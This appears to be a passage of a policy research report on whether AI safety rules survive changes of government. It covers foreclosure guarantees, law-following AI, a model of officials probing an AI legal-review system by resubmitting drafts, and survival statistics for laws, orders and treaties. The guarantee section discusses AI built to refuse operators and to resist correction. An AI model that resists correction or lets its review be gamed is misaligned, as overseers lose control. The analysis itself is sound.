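A company may resist an order from its own government, as Anthropic did when the Department of Defense wanted it to drop its restrictions. But the company remains subject to that government's laws and may depend on its contracts. Engineers can make a controller harder to command by splitting a signing key among several organisations, all of which must approve a change. Each organisation then becomes a veto player, but extra veto players add little protection if they all respond to the same pressure, as is also true of the House, the Senate and the president. One government could order every key holder in its territory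 to comply, so the key holders would need to be in different countries.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, take the idea of a foreign controller further. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little influence and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. An aggressive American government might try to retake them by force, but it would have to do so before the host could react. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today. They also point out that a lock under domestic control has limits. The electronic locks on nuclear weapons can stop an unauthorised individual from firing one, but not the military as a whole.

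The cost of rebuilding a model without the safeguard tends to fall as computers improve, but better computers do not make a statute easier to repeal. If training that model costs $1 billion today and the price halves every year, it will cost $62.5 million after one four-year presidential term. A successor who would not have paid $1 billion might well pay $62.5 million.

### Guarantees across generations of AI

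Developers replace their models often and use existing ones to help build the next. A safeguard in one model may therefore be irrelevant within a year or two, even if nobody removes it. Patell and Guest examine this problem in an extreme case, in which AI gives the United States enough military power to overwhelm any rival. A country that expected this might start a preventive war, so the United States would want to prove that it would not use its power to threaten other countries' survival.

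Political turnover makes this difficult even for a sincere government. Let p be the chance that a restrained United States later becomes aggressive, V the rival's loss if the United States then overwhelms it, and c the rival's cost of fighting a preventive war now. The rival will hold back only if

p ≤ c/V

If being overwhelmed is ten times as bad for the rival as a preventive war, a promise no longer dissuades it from attacking once p, the chance of an aggressive turn, is above 10 per cent. A 5 per cent chance at each of three elections adds up to about 14 per cent, so the rival might believe the present government completely and still decide to attack.

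Patell and Guest therefore consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make aggression difficult or impossible whoever held office. Developers might build AI systems that lack the most dangerous abilities, or that refuse to use them even when ordered to by the operator. Leaving out these abilities is hard because they may arise as a by-product of general progress, and a system that helps with ordinary research could still contribute to new weapons. Nobody can yet make refusals fully reliable, and anyone with the weights can remove them cheaply. A rival would also need evidence that the United States had not retrained the systems it had shown to inspectors and had no others hidden.

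Even a perfect guarantee in one system would have to pass to its successors. The proposed solution is a rule that system n refuses to help build system n + 1 unless n + 1 will have the same guarantee, including this rule. In principle, the guarantee then continues indefinitely, but small risks of failure accumulate. If each handover preserves the guarantee with probability 0.95, it has only about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten handovers. The rule also matters only if developers need system n's help. They could use an older model, a foreign one or their own staff to build a successor without the guarantee.

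A lasting guarantee also conflicts with AI safety researchers' aim that people be able to correct a system that turns out to have the wrong goals. Anyone who can change a system's goals to fix a mistake can also change them to remove a guarantee. Patell and Guest acknowledge that their mechanism would probably suppress this ability by design, and that someone could use the same technique to lock in malicious principles. Developers could allow corrections only with the consent of several independent parties, but the guarantee would then last only as long as those parties were willing to refuse changes that would remove it.

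Weaker guarantees might still be useful. A rival may doubt that AI will ever give the United States so much power, and may expect to catch up if it does. The guarantee then only has to reduce the rival's fear for a limited time. Patell and Guest suggest starting with model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into them, and the government could adopt a public procedure for changing the specifications and require audits if anyone removed the guarantee. These steps would make a change of course more visible and somewhat harder, but a determined successor could still reverse them.

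### Law-following AI and changes in the law

If an AI system had to follow the law instead of one fixed principle, its duties could change without retraining. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter proposed this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to. They are most concerned about government, where AI agents could replace officials who might have refused an illegal order. Patell and Guest mention a related proposal, treaty-following AI, which would apply the same approach to treaties such as the United Nations Charter.

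If a system is built to follow the law, how well it protects a safety commitment depends on which law it follows after a change of government. A system that follows current law would stop applying a rule once it was repealed. It would have dropped the requirements of Executive Order 14110 on the day Trump revoked the order, and it would stop observing a treaty once a withdrawal took effect. This design makes a rule harder to ignore while it is in force, though it does not protect the rule from being repealed.

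That can still be a large gain. In the earlier example with three independent veto players, a testing statute's chance of losing its effect rose to nearly 0.5 if the president could stop enforcing it. If government systems refused to act against the statute and the president could not replace or retrain them, that chance would fall towards 0.125, the chance of formal repeal. The second condition is hard to meet, because the executive branch would normally control its own systems.

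Developers could instead build the system to follow the law as it stood at deployment. The system would then keep following the old safety rules after their repeal, but it would also disobey valid new laws, including stricter safety laws. This would in effect let one legislature bind the next, which American courts do not let legislatures do by statute. A new government would have good reason to switch the system off, and voters might well agree.

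Neither design settles disputes about what the current law means. The War Powers Resolution, for example, generally requires an American president to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress authorises them. Patell and Guest recall that in 2011 the State Department's legal adviser argued that the American operation in Libya did not amount to "hostilities", and that in 2018 a Justice Department opinion concluded that air strikes on Syria did not amount to war in the constitutional sense. An AI system that accepted the executive's interpretation would have allowed both operations, while one that relied on its own might block an elected president on a question that no court had decided.

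Literal compliance can also be dangerous. The War Powers Consultation Act, a 2014 bill that Congress never passed, would have covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. Patell and Guest note that a first strike with AI weapons might involve no soldiers and end within a week. A system that applied the bill's definition literally would have no reason to object. Someone must also tell the system when the law has changed, and whoever maintains its legal database and decides which opinions count as authoritative partly controls it.

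### Peterson's model of inherited compliance systems

A later government may be able to defeat a compliance system without changing it. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models a government that uses AI to help make and check its administrative decisions. The AI can only estimate the probability that an action is lawful, so officials set thresholds and procedures that determine whether the action passes or is flagged for delay, revision or blocking. Peterson calls the boundary between these two results the alignment surface. "Alignment" here means agreement with law and procedure, not the broader idea from AI safety. A later government can find this boundary by submitting one draft after another.

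In a traditional agency, a president who wanted to use regulators against political opponents would have to persuade many officials to bend the rules and give consistent reasons for doing so, and some might refuse or leak the plan. If AI reviewed the agency's decisions, a few loyal officials could revise each decision until it passed, and reuse whatever worked.

The model has three stages:

- Safeguards: legislators and officials decide who may submit proposals, who controls the review and how quickly people can challenge a decision. These safeguards, r, change slowly.
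- Adoption: institutions under pressure to save time and money choose the scale of AI review, x, which is the share of official activity that goes through it. They also choose its codification, s, meaning how standardised and repeatable it is, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Turnover: a successor inherits the system. With probability δ the successor is an autocrat who wants to weaken the checks on executive power.

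At the adoption stage, institutions choose x and s to maximise

λG(x, s) − C(x, s) − δΩF(x, s, r)

Here G is the public benefit of the system, λ the pressure to modernise, C the cost, Ω the loss if democratic checks fail, and F the chance that an autocrat in office makes them fail. Peterson thus assumes that the people who adopt the system act in good faith and account for future turnover.

An autocrat who breaks the law openly gets away with it with probability F₀. The autocrat can instead look for actions of disputed legality that pass review and still weaken the checks. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of both passing review and being harmful, and half of such actions stay in place long enough to matter. The chance of at least one success in twenty attempts at one kind of decision is then 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.5)²⁰, or about 10 per cent. With twenty attempts at each of ten kinds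 of decision, it rises to about 63 per cent.

Peterson simplifies this search into the formula

p = 1 − e^(−μ), where μ = μ₀ + ηxs

The term μ₀ is the risk that exists without standardised AI review, and η measures how much scale and codification add to it. Good safeguards reduce both. To keep p at or below a chosen limit p̄, the government needs

μ₀ + ηxs ≤ −ln(1 − p̄)

With a limit of 50 per cent, μ₀ = 0.1, η = 2 and s = 0.8, the critical scale is 0.37. If AI review covers more than 37 per cent of official activity, an autocrat is more likely than not to find a way through. Safeguards that cut η to 1 would raise the critical scale to 0.74. A government could cross the threshold through a series of small expansions, each of which looked sensible when an agency proposed it.

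Codification has two opposing effects. Clear rules and good records make open abuse easier to catch, but stable rules also make the boundary easier to learn. The total risk is

F = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−μ)

The table uses Peterson's example, in which open abuse becomes exponentially less likely as codification rises. The illustrative values are F₀ = 0.6e^(−4s), μ₀ = 0.1, η = 2 and x = 0.5.

| Codification (s) | Open abuse succeeds (F₀) | Abuse that passes review succeeds (p) | Total risk (F) |
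|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 0.275 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The first steps toward codification reduce the total risk because they prevent so much open abuse. Beyond a codification level of about 0.275, further codification increases the risk, and a fully codified system is slightly more dangerous than one with no codification. In general, the risk starts to rise when (1 − F₀)ηx, the added danger from a more predictable boundary, exceeds −∂F₀/∂s, the remaining gain against open abuse. Peterson proves that the effect of codification on risk changes direction at most once if the gains against open abuse diminish as codification increases.

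Agencies cannot easily avoid the problem by leaving more decisions to human judgment. If staff can review 10 per cent of all cases by hand, they can check up to a fifth of the AI system's cases when it covers half of all cases, but only a tenth when it covers every case. Expanding the system therefore pushes the agency to define doubtful cases more narrowly and make its rules more uniform. A budget crisis that increases the pressure to modernise can push both scale and codification past the threshold, even if nobody has weakened the safeguards.

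The system may stay past the threshold after the crisis ends, because agencies have by then built their services around it and larger systems cost more to take apart. A later democratic government might inherit the example system with its boundary standardised to a level of 0.9, where p is 63 per cent. It would need to lower that level to 0.59 to bring p back to 50 per cent. Cheap repairs might bring the level to 0.7, where p is 55 per cent, but each further repair might cost more than it seemed to be worth. Peterson sets out conditions under which every best choice for that government is a partial repair that leaves the risk above the limit. The machinery is then functionally entrenched, but the purposes it was built to serve are not protected.

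In Peterson's model, codification has two parts: records that help outsiders check decisions, which always reduce the risk, and a more uniform boundary, which always increases it. Peterson does not conclude that agencies should keep fewer records. Agencies could keep detailed logs but limit how many versions of a proposal officials may submit, separate the people who test proposals from those who carry them out, and let courts reverse harmful decisions quickly.

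The model contains no data, and nobody knows how large η is in a real agency. Clearer rules might also settle so many disputed cases that little room for abuse remained, and the dilemma could then disappear. Peterson predicts that after a change of government, contested actions will pass review more often where AI systems cover more decisions and insiders can test drafts quickly. Researchers could check this by comparing agencies. The model also assumes that the successor leaves the inherited safeguards alone, although an autocrat could begin by dismissing the reviewers or cutting the courts' budget. Peterson says the next step is to model how safeguards weaken over time.

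## Statistical studies of statutes, programs and executive orders

Political scientists have followed thousands of American laws, programmes, agencies and executive orders to see how long they last. Many of their studies use the hazard rate, which is the chance that something still in place at the start of a year ends during that year. If 200 programmes are running on 1 January and four close by the end of December, the hazard rate is 2 per cent.

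Averaging lifespans would be misleading because many programmes are still running when the data end. A programme that began in 1998 and was still running in 2003 has no completed lifespan, and leaving it out would make programmes look shorter-lived than they are. A hazard rate includes it among the programmes at risk in each of those years and requires no assumption about what happened to it later.

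### The yearly risk to a federal programme

Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, followed 2,059 American federal programmes from 1971 to 2003. During a programme's first decade, its chance of being restructured or ended was 4 to 5 per cent a year, and its chance of being ended was about 1 per cent a year.

To find the share of programmes that survive for n years at a constant hazard rate h, one multiplies the yearly chances of survival:

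S(n) = (1 − h)ⁿ

The table applies this formula to the three rates. It assumes that the rates for the first decade continue through the second.

| Yearly hazard | Survive 4 years | Survive 10 years | Survive 20 years | Sum of 20 yearly hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (death) | 96% | 90% | 82% | 20% |
| 4% (restructuring or death, low estimate) | 85% | 66% | 44% | 80% |
| 5% (restructuring or death, high estimate) | 81% | 60% | 36% | 100% |

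Berry, Burden and Howell also claim that every programme changes within 20 years, which does not follow from these rates. The claim probably comes from the sum in the last column, called the cumulative hazard. This sum is not a probability, since at 5 per cent a year it would reach 150 per cent after 30 years. Each year's 5 per cent applies only to the programmes that have not yet changed. With a cumulative hazard of H, the unchanged share is roughly e^(−H), so a cumulative hazard of 100 per cent leaves about 37 per cent of programmes unchanged.

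The claim could still be right if the risk rose steeply with age. It would have to average about 34 per cent a year in the second decade to bring the share of unchanged programmes down from 60 per cent after ten years to 1 per cent after twenty. At the reported rates, more than a third of programmes would reach their twentieth year without restructuring, and about four-fifths would still exist.

Hazard rates often fall with age, which would make the 20-year figures in the table too low. The average hazard can fall even if no programme becomes safer. Suppose half of all new programmes have a hazard of 10 per cent a year and half have a hazard of 1 per cent. The average starts at 5.5 per cent and drops to about 3.5 per cent after ten years, because about two-thirds of the high-hazard programmes have ended by then. A safety rule that has survived ten years may have had a low hazard from the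 start.

Programmes were at greater risk when the majority that had enacted them lost seats. As an illustration, if a loss of seats doubled the annual hazard of death from 1 to 2 per cent for a decade, 82 per cent of programmes would survive the decade, compared with 90 per cent otherwise. If it doubled the annual hazard of restructuring or death from 5 to 10 per cent, only 35 per cent would get through the decade unchanged, compared with 60 per cent. These figures suggest that supporters of a testing programme should worry more about a new majority rewriting it than about one abolishing it. Rewriting could replace an outdated test with a better one, or it could remove everything that made the programme useful.

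### Agencies and amended laws

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of the 175 federal agencies in existence in 1923, or 85 per cent, still existed in 1973. This implies a hazard of about 0.3 per cent a year. By contrast, David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that 62 per cent of the agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997, and that political turnover was one of the main causes.

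Differences between the two samples explain much of the disagreement. Kaufman began with agencies that had already lasted until 1923, some of them more than a century old. Kaufman also compared only two dates, so an agency that opened in 1933 and closed in 1943 does not appear. Lewis tracked agencies from their creation and therefore included the many that closed early. A new body for testing AI models would have more in common with Lewis's agencies than with the departments and bureaus already well established in 1923.

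Counts of this kind also depend on how the researcher defines termination. The Office of Technology Assessment lost its funding and staff in 1995, but its founding statute was never repealed, so a count of statutes would list it as surviving. Such a count will overstate survival whenever a later government defunds an agency without repealing its statute, and the error will be larger if governments find defunding easier than repeal.

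Laws can change without ending. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) studied how soon Congress amends significant laws. Laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than those written by strong, unified coalitions, which could protect the policies they preferred. Divided government at the time of enactment, disagreement between the House and Senate, later political conditions, the courts and features of the law itself also affected the chance of amendment.

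This result seems to conflict with the common advice that safety advocates should seek a bipartisan compromise because it will last, and with the argument in *Superstatutory Entrenchment* that the big environmental laws survived because they were moderate. But it can be reconciled with both, because Maltzman and Shipan count amendments that strengthen a law as well as those that weaken it. A compromise may need repeated adjustment and still keep its core for decades, while a law written by a unified coalition may go unamended for years until a later majority repeals it outright. For a fast-moving subject like AI, frequent amendment could even be a good sign.

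### State policies decided by close votes

A law may last because many people support it, so comparing popular laws with unpopular ones cannot show what difference passing them made. *Persistence in Policy* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) addresses this problem by studying more than 800 policies that came within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage in referendums held in a selection of American states since 1900.

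The method is called a regression discontinuity design. *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* (2023) defines its "sharp" form as one in which a case receives the treatment only if an observed score exceeds a known threshold. Here the score is the share of yes votes, the threshold is usually 50 per cent, and the treatment is passage. A state where 50.4 per cent of voters approved a policy probably resembles one where 49.6 per cent did, because rain in one city or a mistake in a campaign advertisement might have reversed either result. If the policy is much more likely to be in force decades later where it narrowly passed than where it narrowly failed, the vote itself is probably the reason.

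Let v be the yes vote in per cent, and let Y be 1 if the policy is in force t years later and 0 if it is not. The effect of passage is the jump in the average of Y at the threshold:

τ(t) = lim(v↓50) E[Y | v] − lim(v↑50) E[Y | v]

The first term is the chance that a policy is in force if it barely passed, and the second is the chance if it barely failed. After 100 years, just under 80 per cent of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that barely failed. According to *Zach Freitas-Groff*, Stanford IRiSS's profile of the author, the gap was also about 40 percentage points after 20 and 40 years.

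The 80 per cent is the relevant figure for judging whether a safety law will still be in force after several changes of government. It corresponds to an average loss of only about 0.2 per cent a year, although a policy that a state repealed and later restored would also count as in force. The 40-point gap measures how much passing a policy affected whether it was in force later. It starts at 100 points on the day of the vote and shrinks by about 60. Roughly 40 of those points come from failed policies that passed later, and only about 20 from policies that passed but were no longer in force. Most of the narrowing happened in the first few years or decades, and then both rates levelled off.

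These second attempts complicate the method. A school district that narrowly rejects a spending plan may approve a similar one two years later, so comparing it with a district that approved the plan at once mixes the effects of both votes. *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* is about this problem, which many researchers handle with a technique that Cellini, Ferreira and Rothstein introduced in 2010. Freitas-Groff used the technique to estimate the effect of a successful campaign for a policy that nobody would otherwise propose again, and got about 60 points instead of 40. The calculation assumes that passage has the same lasting effect on a fifth attempt as on a first.

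Charities that fund political campaigns have typically assumed that winning a vote brings a policy forward by about five years. Freitas-Groff thinks the real figure is more than ten times that. Because the gap barely narrowed after the first few decades, Freitas-Groff estimates that passing a policy probably adds at least 100 years, on average, to its time in force.

#### Why the policies lasted

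Freitas-Groff argues that these outcomes last because people stop paying attention. A policy tends to reach the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then falls back towards normal, and few politicians or campaigners have a reason to reopen the question. The policy stays in force, or stays rejected, even if voters would now choose differently. According to the Stanford IRiSS profile, many policies are therefore out of line with social welfare.

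Several other explanations fit the data less well. Neither a five-point rating of importance nor official forecasts of a policy's cost predicted how long it lasted, whereas important policies should have disappeared faster if the survivors were just too trivial to repeal. The effect grew when Freitas-Groff removed obsolete policies, so obsolescence does not explain it either. Freitas-Groff also found no sign that voters had changed their minds after seeing a policy work or that policies had created their own supporters. The kind of policy feedback that protects Social Security therefore seems unusual, at least among policies that go to a close referendum.

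Policies that had received more news coverage before the election, or that directly affected more people, did persist less. AI safety rules will probably get much more attention than the typical state referendum, and that attention may keep rising after they pass. Congress already has several rival bills on frontier models, and the president has changed course on testing within a month. Each new model or incident gives both sides a reason to reopen the rules. We should therefore not expect four-fifths of today's AI laws to be in force in 2126. In the referendum data, though, the effect of attention was modest, and the defeats of prominent policies were also less permanent.

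A narrow technical rule might escape some of this scrutiny. For example, a clause requiring a standards agency to keep records of test results could survive for decades because nobody outside the agency thinks about it. The parts of a safety law that restrict what large companies may release are much less likely to be overlooked.

#### Beyond close votes

Regression discontinuity measures the effect of passage only for cases near the threshold. A later version of Freitas-Groff's paper adds a simulation of policies with more than 55 per cent support, for which the effect after 100 years was about a quarter smaller because a popular policy that fails is likely to pass eventually. This does not mean that popular policies are easier to repeal.

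States that require a supermajority for a referendum offer a rough test of formal entrenchment. Repeal was slightly less common there, as expected, but the estimates were too noisy to establish a difference, and overall persistence appeared similar to that in other states. If policies come up for another vote because they attract attention, whether anyone calls for that vote may matter more than the size of the majority required.

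Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in smaller samples of foreign referendums, state laws and bills in Congress, but proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. The same happened with taxes, which legislators can raise or lower by degrees. A yes-or-no rule such as a ban leaves less room for this. An AI testing requirement has many adjustable parts, including the pass mark, the list of covered models and the size of the fine, so its opponents can bargain over each without proposing repeal.

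### How often presidents revoke orders

Most executive orders remain formally in place, even though they are easy to revoke. Lowande and Poznansky's *Executive Action that Lasts* examined nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and 18 January 2021 and found that presidents had never revoked 74 per cent of them. This share includes recent orders that no successor had yet been able to revoke, so it is not a forecast of how many will last.

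Lowande and Poznansky's more useful figure is the 11 per cent chance that a president revokes an order during the next full presidential term, or about 3 per cent a year. The chance per term was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the order dated from a period when one party held both the presidency and Congress. The usual explanation for this last result is that a president who faces a hostile Congress writes more moderate orders, which successors find less objectionable.

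That is the reverse of what Maltzman and Shipan found for statutes, where unified coalitions produced more durable laws. The difference may arise because several veto players can block the reversal of a one-sided statute, while the next president alone can revoke a one-sided order. The studies also measure different outcomes, amendments for statutes and revocations for orders.

Formal revocation is a poor measure of whether an order still has any effect. In 1986 President Reagan issued a single order that revoked more than 360 others, about 23 per cent of all the revocations in an earlier dataset. The White House described them as "obsolete or inactive", but until then they would have counted as surviving. Without Reagan's order, the share of orders that presidents have revoked would fall from about a quarter to about a fifth, while American policy would be almost the same. Nobody knows how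 many of the 74 per cent of orders that have not been revoked are also inactive.

Presidents also change orders without revoking them. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on what restrains presidents from changing inherited orders, reports that presidents later altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They amended 21 per cent, revoked 31 per cent and superseded 9 per cent, and some orders fell into more than one group. Almost all the amendments were limited; fewer than 1 per cent essentially rewrote an order. Presidents were less likely to alter an order when they faced an opposing or united Congress and when the public disapproved of them. A president who opposed an AI testing order might therefore leave it alone for several years because Congress could retaliate, for example by cutting funds or holding hearings.

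#### Outcomes that repeal cannot undo

Lowande and Poznansky focused mainly on outcome immutability, the degree to which repealing a policy cannot undo its effects. If a president sells a building or declassifies a document, a successor can revoke the order but cannot easily recover the building or make the document secret again. Revoking the order then does little more than show supporters where the new president stands.

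Lowande and Poznansky counted an order as having immutable outcomes if it did any of three things:

- It released assets or staff that the government could not recover.
- It physically moved or altered property.
- It assigned assets or staff to a specific purpose.

Orders that set up a commission or prescribed a procedure did not count, even if they later led to something permanent. A computer sorted 63 per cent of the orders by phrases in their titles, and the two researchers read the rest without knowing the date or the president. When they independently sorted a sample of 200, they agreed on 89 per cent.

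About 41 per cent of all orders met the definition. Presidents had revoked 21 per cent of these and 30 per cent of the others, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. Even after controlling for political conditions, an order with immutable outcomes was 6.6 percentage points less likely to be revoked in the next term.

Lowande and Poznansky also expected a change of party to matter less for orders with immutable outcomes, but the evidence for this is weak. A change of party clearly raised the risk for ordinary orders, while its effect on orders with immutable outcomes could have been positive, negative or zero. However, the estimated difference between the two kinds of order was not statistically significant, so it might well be due to chance.

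The definition of "immutable" is also broader than the word suggests. It included orders with phrases such as "imposing sanctions" and "blocking property", yet a later president can lift sanctions with a signature. Orders raising pay also counted. Some of these orders may have survived because nobody objected to them. But outside ratings of significance were higher on average for the immutable orders than for the rest, so not all of them were routine.

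A dispute over military equipment shows the mechanism more clearly. In 2015 President Obama ordered local police to return tracked armoured vehicles, grenade launchers and bayonets that they had received from the armed forces, and they did so within six months. The Department of Defense had no use for most of this equipment and scrapped much of it. Soldiers in Michigan blew up some of the vehicles in target practice. President Trump revoked the order in 2017, but this had no practical effect on what the police received.

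Obama had the opposite experience with the prison at Guantánamo Bay. On his second day in office, he ordered it closed within a year. About 240 prisoners remained there. Some were hard to try because interrogators had obtained evidence through coercion, and few countries wanted to take the others. Congress also objected. The order stayed in force throughout his presidency, but the prison stayed open. Lowande and Poznansky chose these cases because they expected immutable outcomes in them, so the cases illustrate the theory but do not test it.

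Few AI safety orders would leave such durable results. Executive Order 14409 sets up a procedure for voluntary testing, so it would probably count as easy to undo. If a president revoked it, the government would keep what it had learned from past tests but would have no new models to examine. An order to publish past test results would last better, because a successor could not erase what readers had already learned. Most safety rules try to prevent something, which can happen as soon as a successor lifts the rule. Releasing a dangerous model's weights is almost impossible to reverse, so a short gap in a rule against it could do permanent damage, even if a later president restored the rule.

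Modern executive orders are generally easier to undo than older ones. Until the early 1950s, most orders directly changed what the government did with its property or staff. Since the Reagan administration, only about one in five has done so, partly because the government has already given away or assigned much of what it had. A survival rate that includes orders from as far back as 1937 therefore overstates how well orders signed today will last.

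#### How firm the results are

Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017) had earlier used survival analysis on executive orders from 1937 to 2013. The data supported Thrower's theory that an order's lifespan depends on its own features and on the changing political climate. Lowande and Poznansky repeated the analysis and found some mistakes in the data. For instance, the original files listed the wrong president for 65 revocations because they recorded only the year and didn't account for a change of president partway through it.

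Correcting the mistakes changed the main results little. The choice of control variables was a more serious problem, because Lowande and Poznansky could make most of the political effects positive, negative or insignificant by adding or removing controls. The effect of disagreement between the old president and the new one was the most robust. Lowande and Poznansky suspect that part of the problem is treating each revocation as a separate event when one document may revoke hundreds of orders, so they preferred to look only at what happened in the next term.

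Both datasets also end before the second Trump administration. According to *Between Two Fires*, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's in 2017. In January 2025 Trump made 78 rescissions, a much larger number, though it included memoranda. Lowande and Poznansky had cited Clinton's order on environmental justice as an example of durability, because it had survived two presidents who disliked the work it supported. Trump revoked it in January 2025, almost 31 years after Clinton signed it. If new presidents now routinely revoke their predecessors' orders in bulk, the 11 per cent figure is too low for any order that a successor dislikes.

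### Constitutions and the problem of comparing forms

Formal entrenchment is not enough to make rules last, even in constitutions. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) estimates that half of the national constitutions adopted since 1789 last no more than about 19 years, and that only about a fifth reach the age of 50. The American constitution is a rare exception. Constitutions tended to last longer if they were detailed, written with the participation of many groups, and fairly easy to amend. A government that cannot amend an inconvenient constitution may replace it instead.

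The table compares the main results. The yearly rates are rough averages, and only those for federal programmes come directly from a study.

| What researchers counted | What they treated as an ending | Result | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal programmes (Berry, Burden and Howell) | Death | Not given as a total | About 1% in the first decade |
| Federal programmes (Berry, Burden and Howell) | Restructuring or death | Not given as a total | 4–5% in the first decade |
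| Agencies that existed in 1923 (Kaufman) | Gone by 1973 | 15% | 0.3% |
| State policies that barely passed (Freitas-Groff) | Not in force after 100 years | Just over 20% | 0.2% |
| Executive orders (Lowande and Poznansky) | Revocation in the next presidential term | 11% | 3% during that term |
| National constitutions (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton) | Replacement or suspension | Half within about 19 years | 4% |

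The figures do not show that turning an executive order into a statutory programme would cut its yearly risk from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, because rules are not assigned to these forms at random. Presidents often use an order when Congress will not pass a law, so orders probably include more of the rules that a future government will want to remove. The figures for constitutions have a similar problem, since countries often write new ones after a war or revolution, when any set of rules would be at risk.

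Suppose that uncontroversial rules have a hazard of 1 per cent a year and controversial ones 6 per cent, whether they are statutes or orders. If 90 per cent of statutes are uncontroversial but only 40 per cent of orders are, the average hazard will be 1.5 per cent for statutes and 4 per cent for orders. Orders would seem to end more than twice as fast, even though the form made no difference. A controversial AI rule would face a 6 per cent annual risk whether it was a statute or an order.

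The form probably matters, since more people must agree to repeal a statute than to revoke an executive order, but these studies cannot measure how much it matters. Freitas-Groff's study of close votes comes nearest to a fair experiment, but it compares policies that passed with policies that failed. To isolate the effect of form, researchers would need many similar rules that became statutes in some places and executive orders in others for reasons unrelated to how much support they had.

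## Treaty withdrawals, counted and examined

When a safety commitment is part of a treaty, foreign governments may still want it kept after the government that made it has lost power. If it is dropped, they can retaliate or stop keeping their own side of the bargain. But withdrawing is usually legally easy, and often takes only a letter.

### How a state leaves

Most modern treaties contain a withdrawal clause. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) found that some clauses let a state leave at any time, while others make it wait a fixed number of years or leave only at set intervals. The most common kind requires advance notice but no reasons, and a typical notice is two or three paragraphs long.

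Arms control treaties usually require a state to explain why it is withdrawing. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, a party could leave only if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests", and it had to tell the other side what those events were. The departing state had to give its reason in public, but nobody had the power to reject it.

Some treaties have no withdrawal clause. Helfer's *Exiting Custom* describes a presumption against leaving them and a duty to give reasonable notice. Leaving any treaty ends only future duties, so a state remains responsible for violations it committed before its exit took effect.

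Negotiators have reasons both to allow exit and to restrict it. More states will join a treaty that is easy to leave, and they may accept stricter duties, but each will put less effort into complying because its partners could leave at any time. If leaving is very hard, some states will refuse to join, and others may cheat when complying becomes burdensome.

A treaty commitment can also fail when no party withdraws. The treaty may expire on a date set in its text. A party may announce that it is suspending its duties, whether or not the treaty allows that, or it may break the rules in secret. Helfer criticises scholars who treat exit and breach as the same thing. A state that cheats normally keeps its place at meetings and its part in monitoring and settling disputes, all of which a state gives up when it leaves. A new government that dislikes a treaty but values the information it gets from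 the other parties therefore has a reason to stay in and cheat.

### Who decides in the United States

The American constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but has no rule for leaving one. In December 1978 President Carter announced that the United States would end its defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, and a year later the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who was right. Four justices considered it a political question for the other branches, and a fifth thought the court should wait until Congress as a whole had confronted the president. When President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty, 32 members of the House sued, and a federal judge dismissed that case too.

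Congress has tried to limit the president's power to withdraw from treaties. In 2019 it required the administration to warn it 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, arguing that the requirement was unconstitutional. A 2023 law forbids the president to withdraw from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but no court has ruled on whether that law binds the president.

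In practice, then, a president can withdraw unilaterally from a treaty that needed 67 senators to approve it, just as a president can revoke an executive order. Rejoining can be much harder. Biden had opposed the Open Skies withdrawal as a candidate, but as president he decided in 2021 not to rejoin, citing Russian violations. By then the Air Force was retiring the two planes that had flown the missions. Some scholars think a president could rejoin a treaty based on the Senate's original vote, but a cautious treaty partner would probably want a new vote.

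Withdrawing from a treaty does not repeal the statutes that Congress passed to carry it out. If Congress had written an AI testing duty into American law to implement a treaty, a president could withdraw from the treaty without Congress but would still need Congress to repeal the duty.

### How often states leave

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. In ten of the twelve five-year periods, withdrawals came to between 0.5 and 1.3 per cent of all the ratifications recorded up to then. That is a hazard of very roughly 0.1 to 0.3 per cent a year, far below the 3 per cent for executive orders. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945 had lost any members. The share was higher among older treaties, at 14 per cent for those concluded from 1945 to 1949.

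Treaties look very safe in these figures partly because many of them require so little that members have no reason to leave. Some of the withdrawals were administrative, as when a government left an old labour convention because it had ratified a newer one. The count excludes secret breaches and treaties that expired.

It also excludes treaties between two states, which the United States and Russia have used for most of their nuclear arms control. A two-state treaty ends when either state leaves, whereas a treaty with 150 members can continue with 149. If each government had an independent 3 per cent chance of leaving in any year, the probability that one government would stay for 20 years would be 0.97²⁰, or 54 per cent, but the probability that both would stay would be only 30 per cent. An AI treaty between the United States and China would have this weakness.

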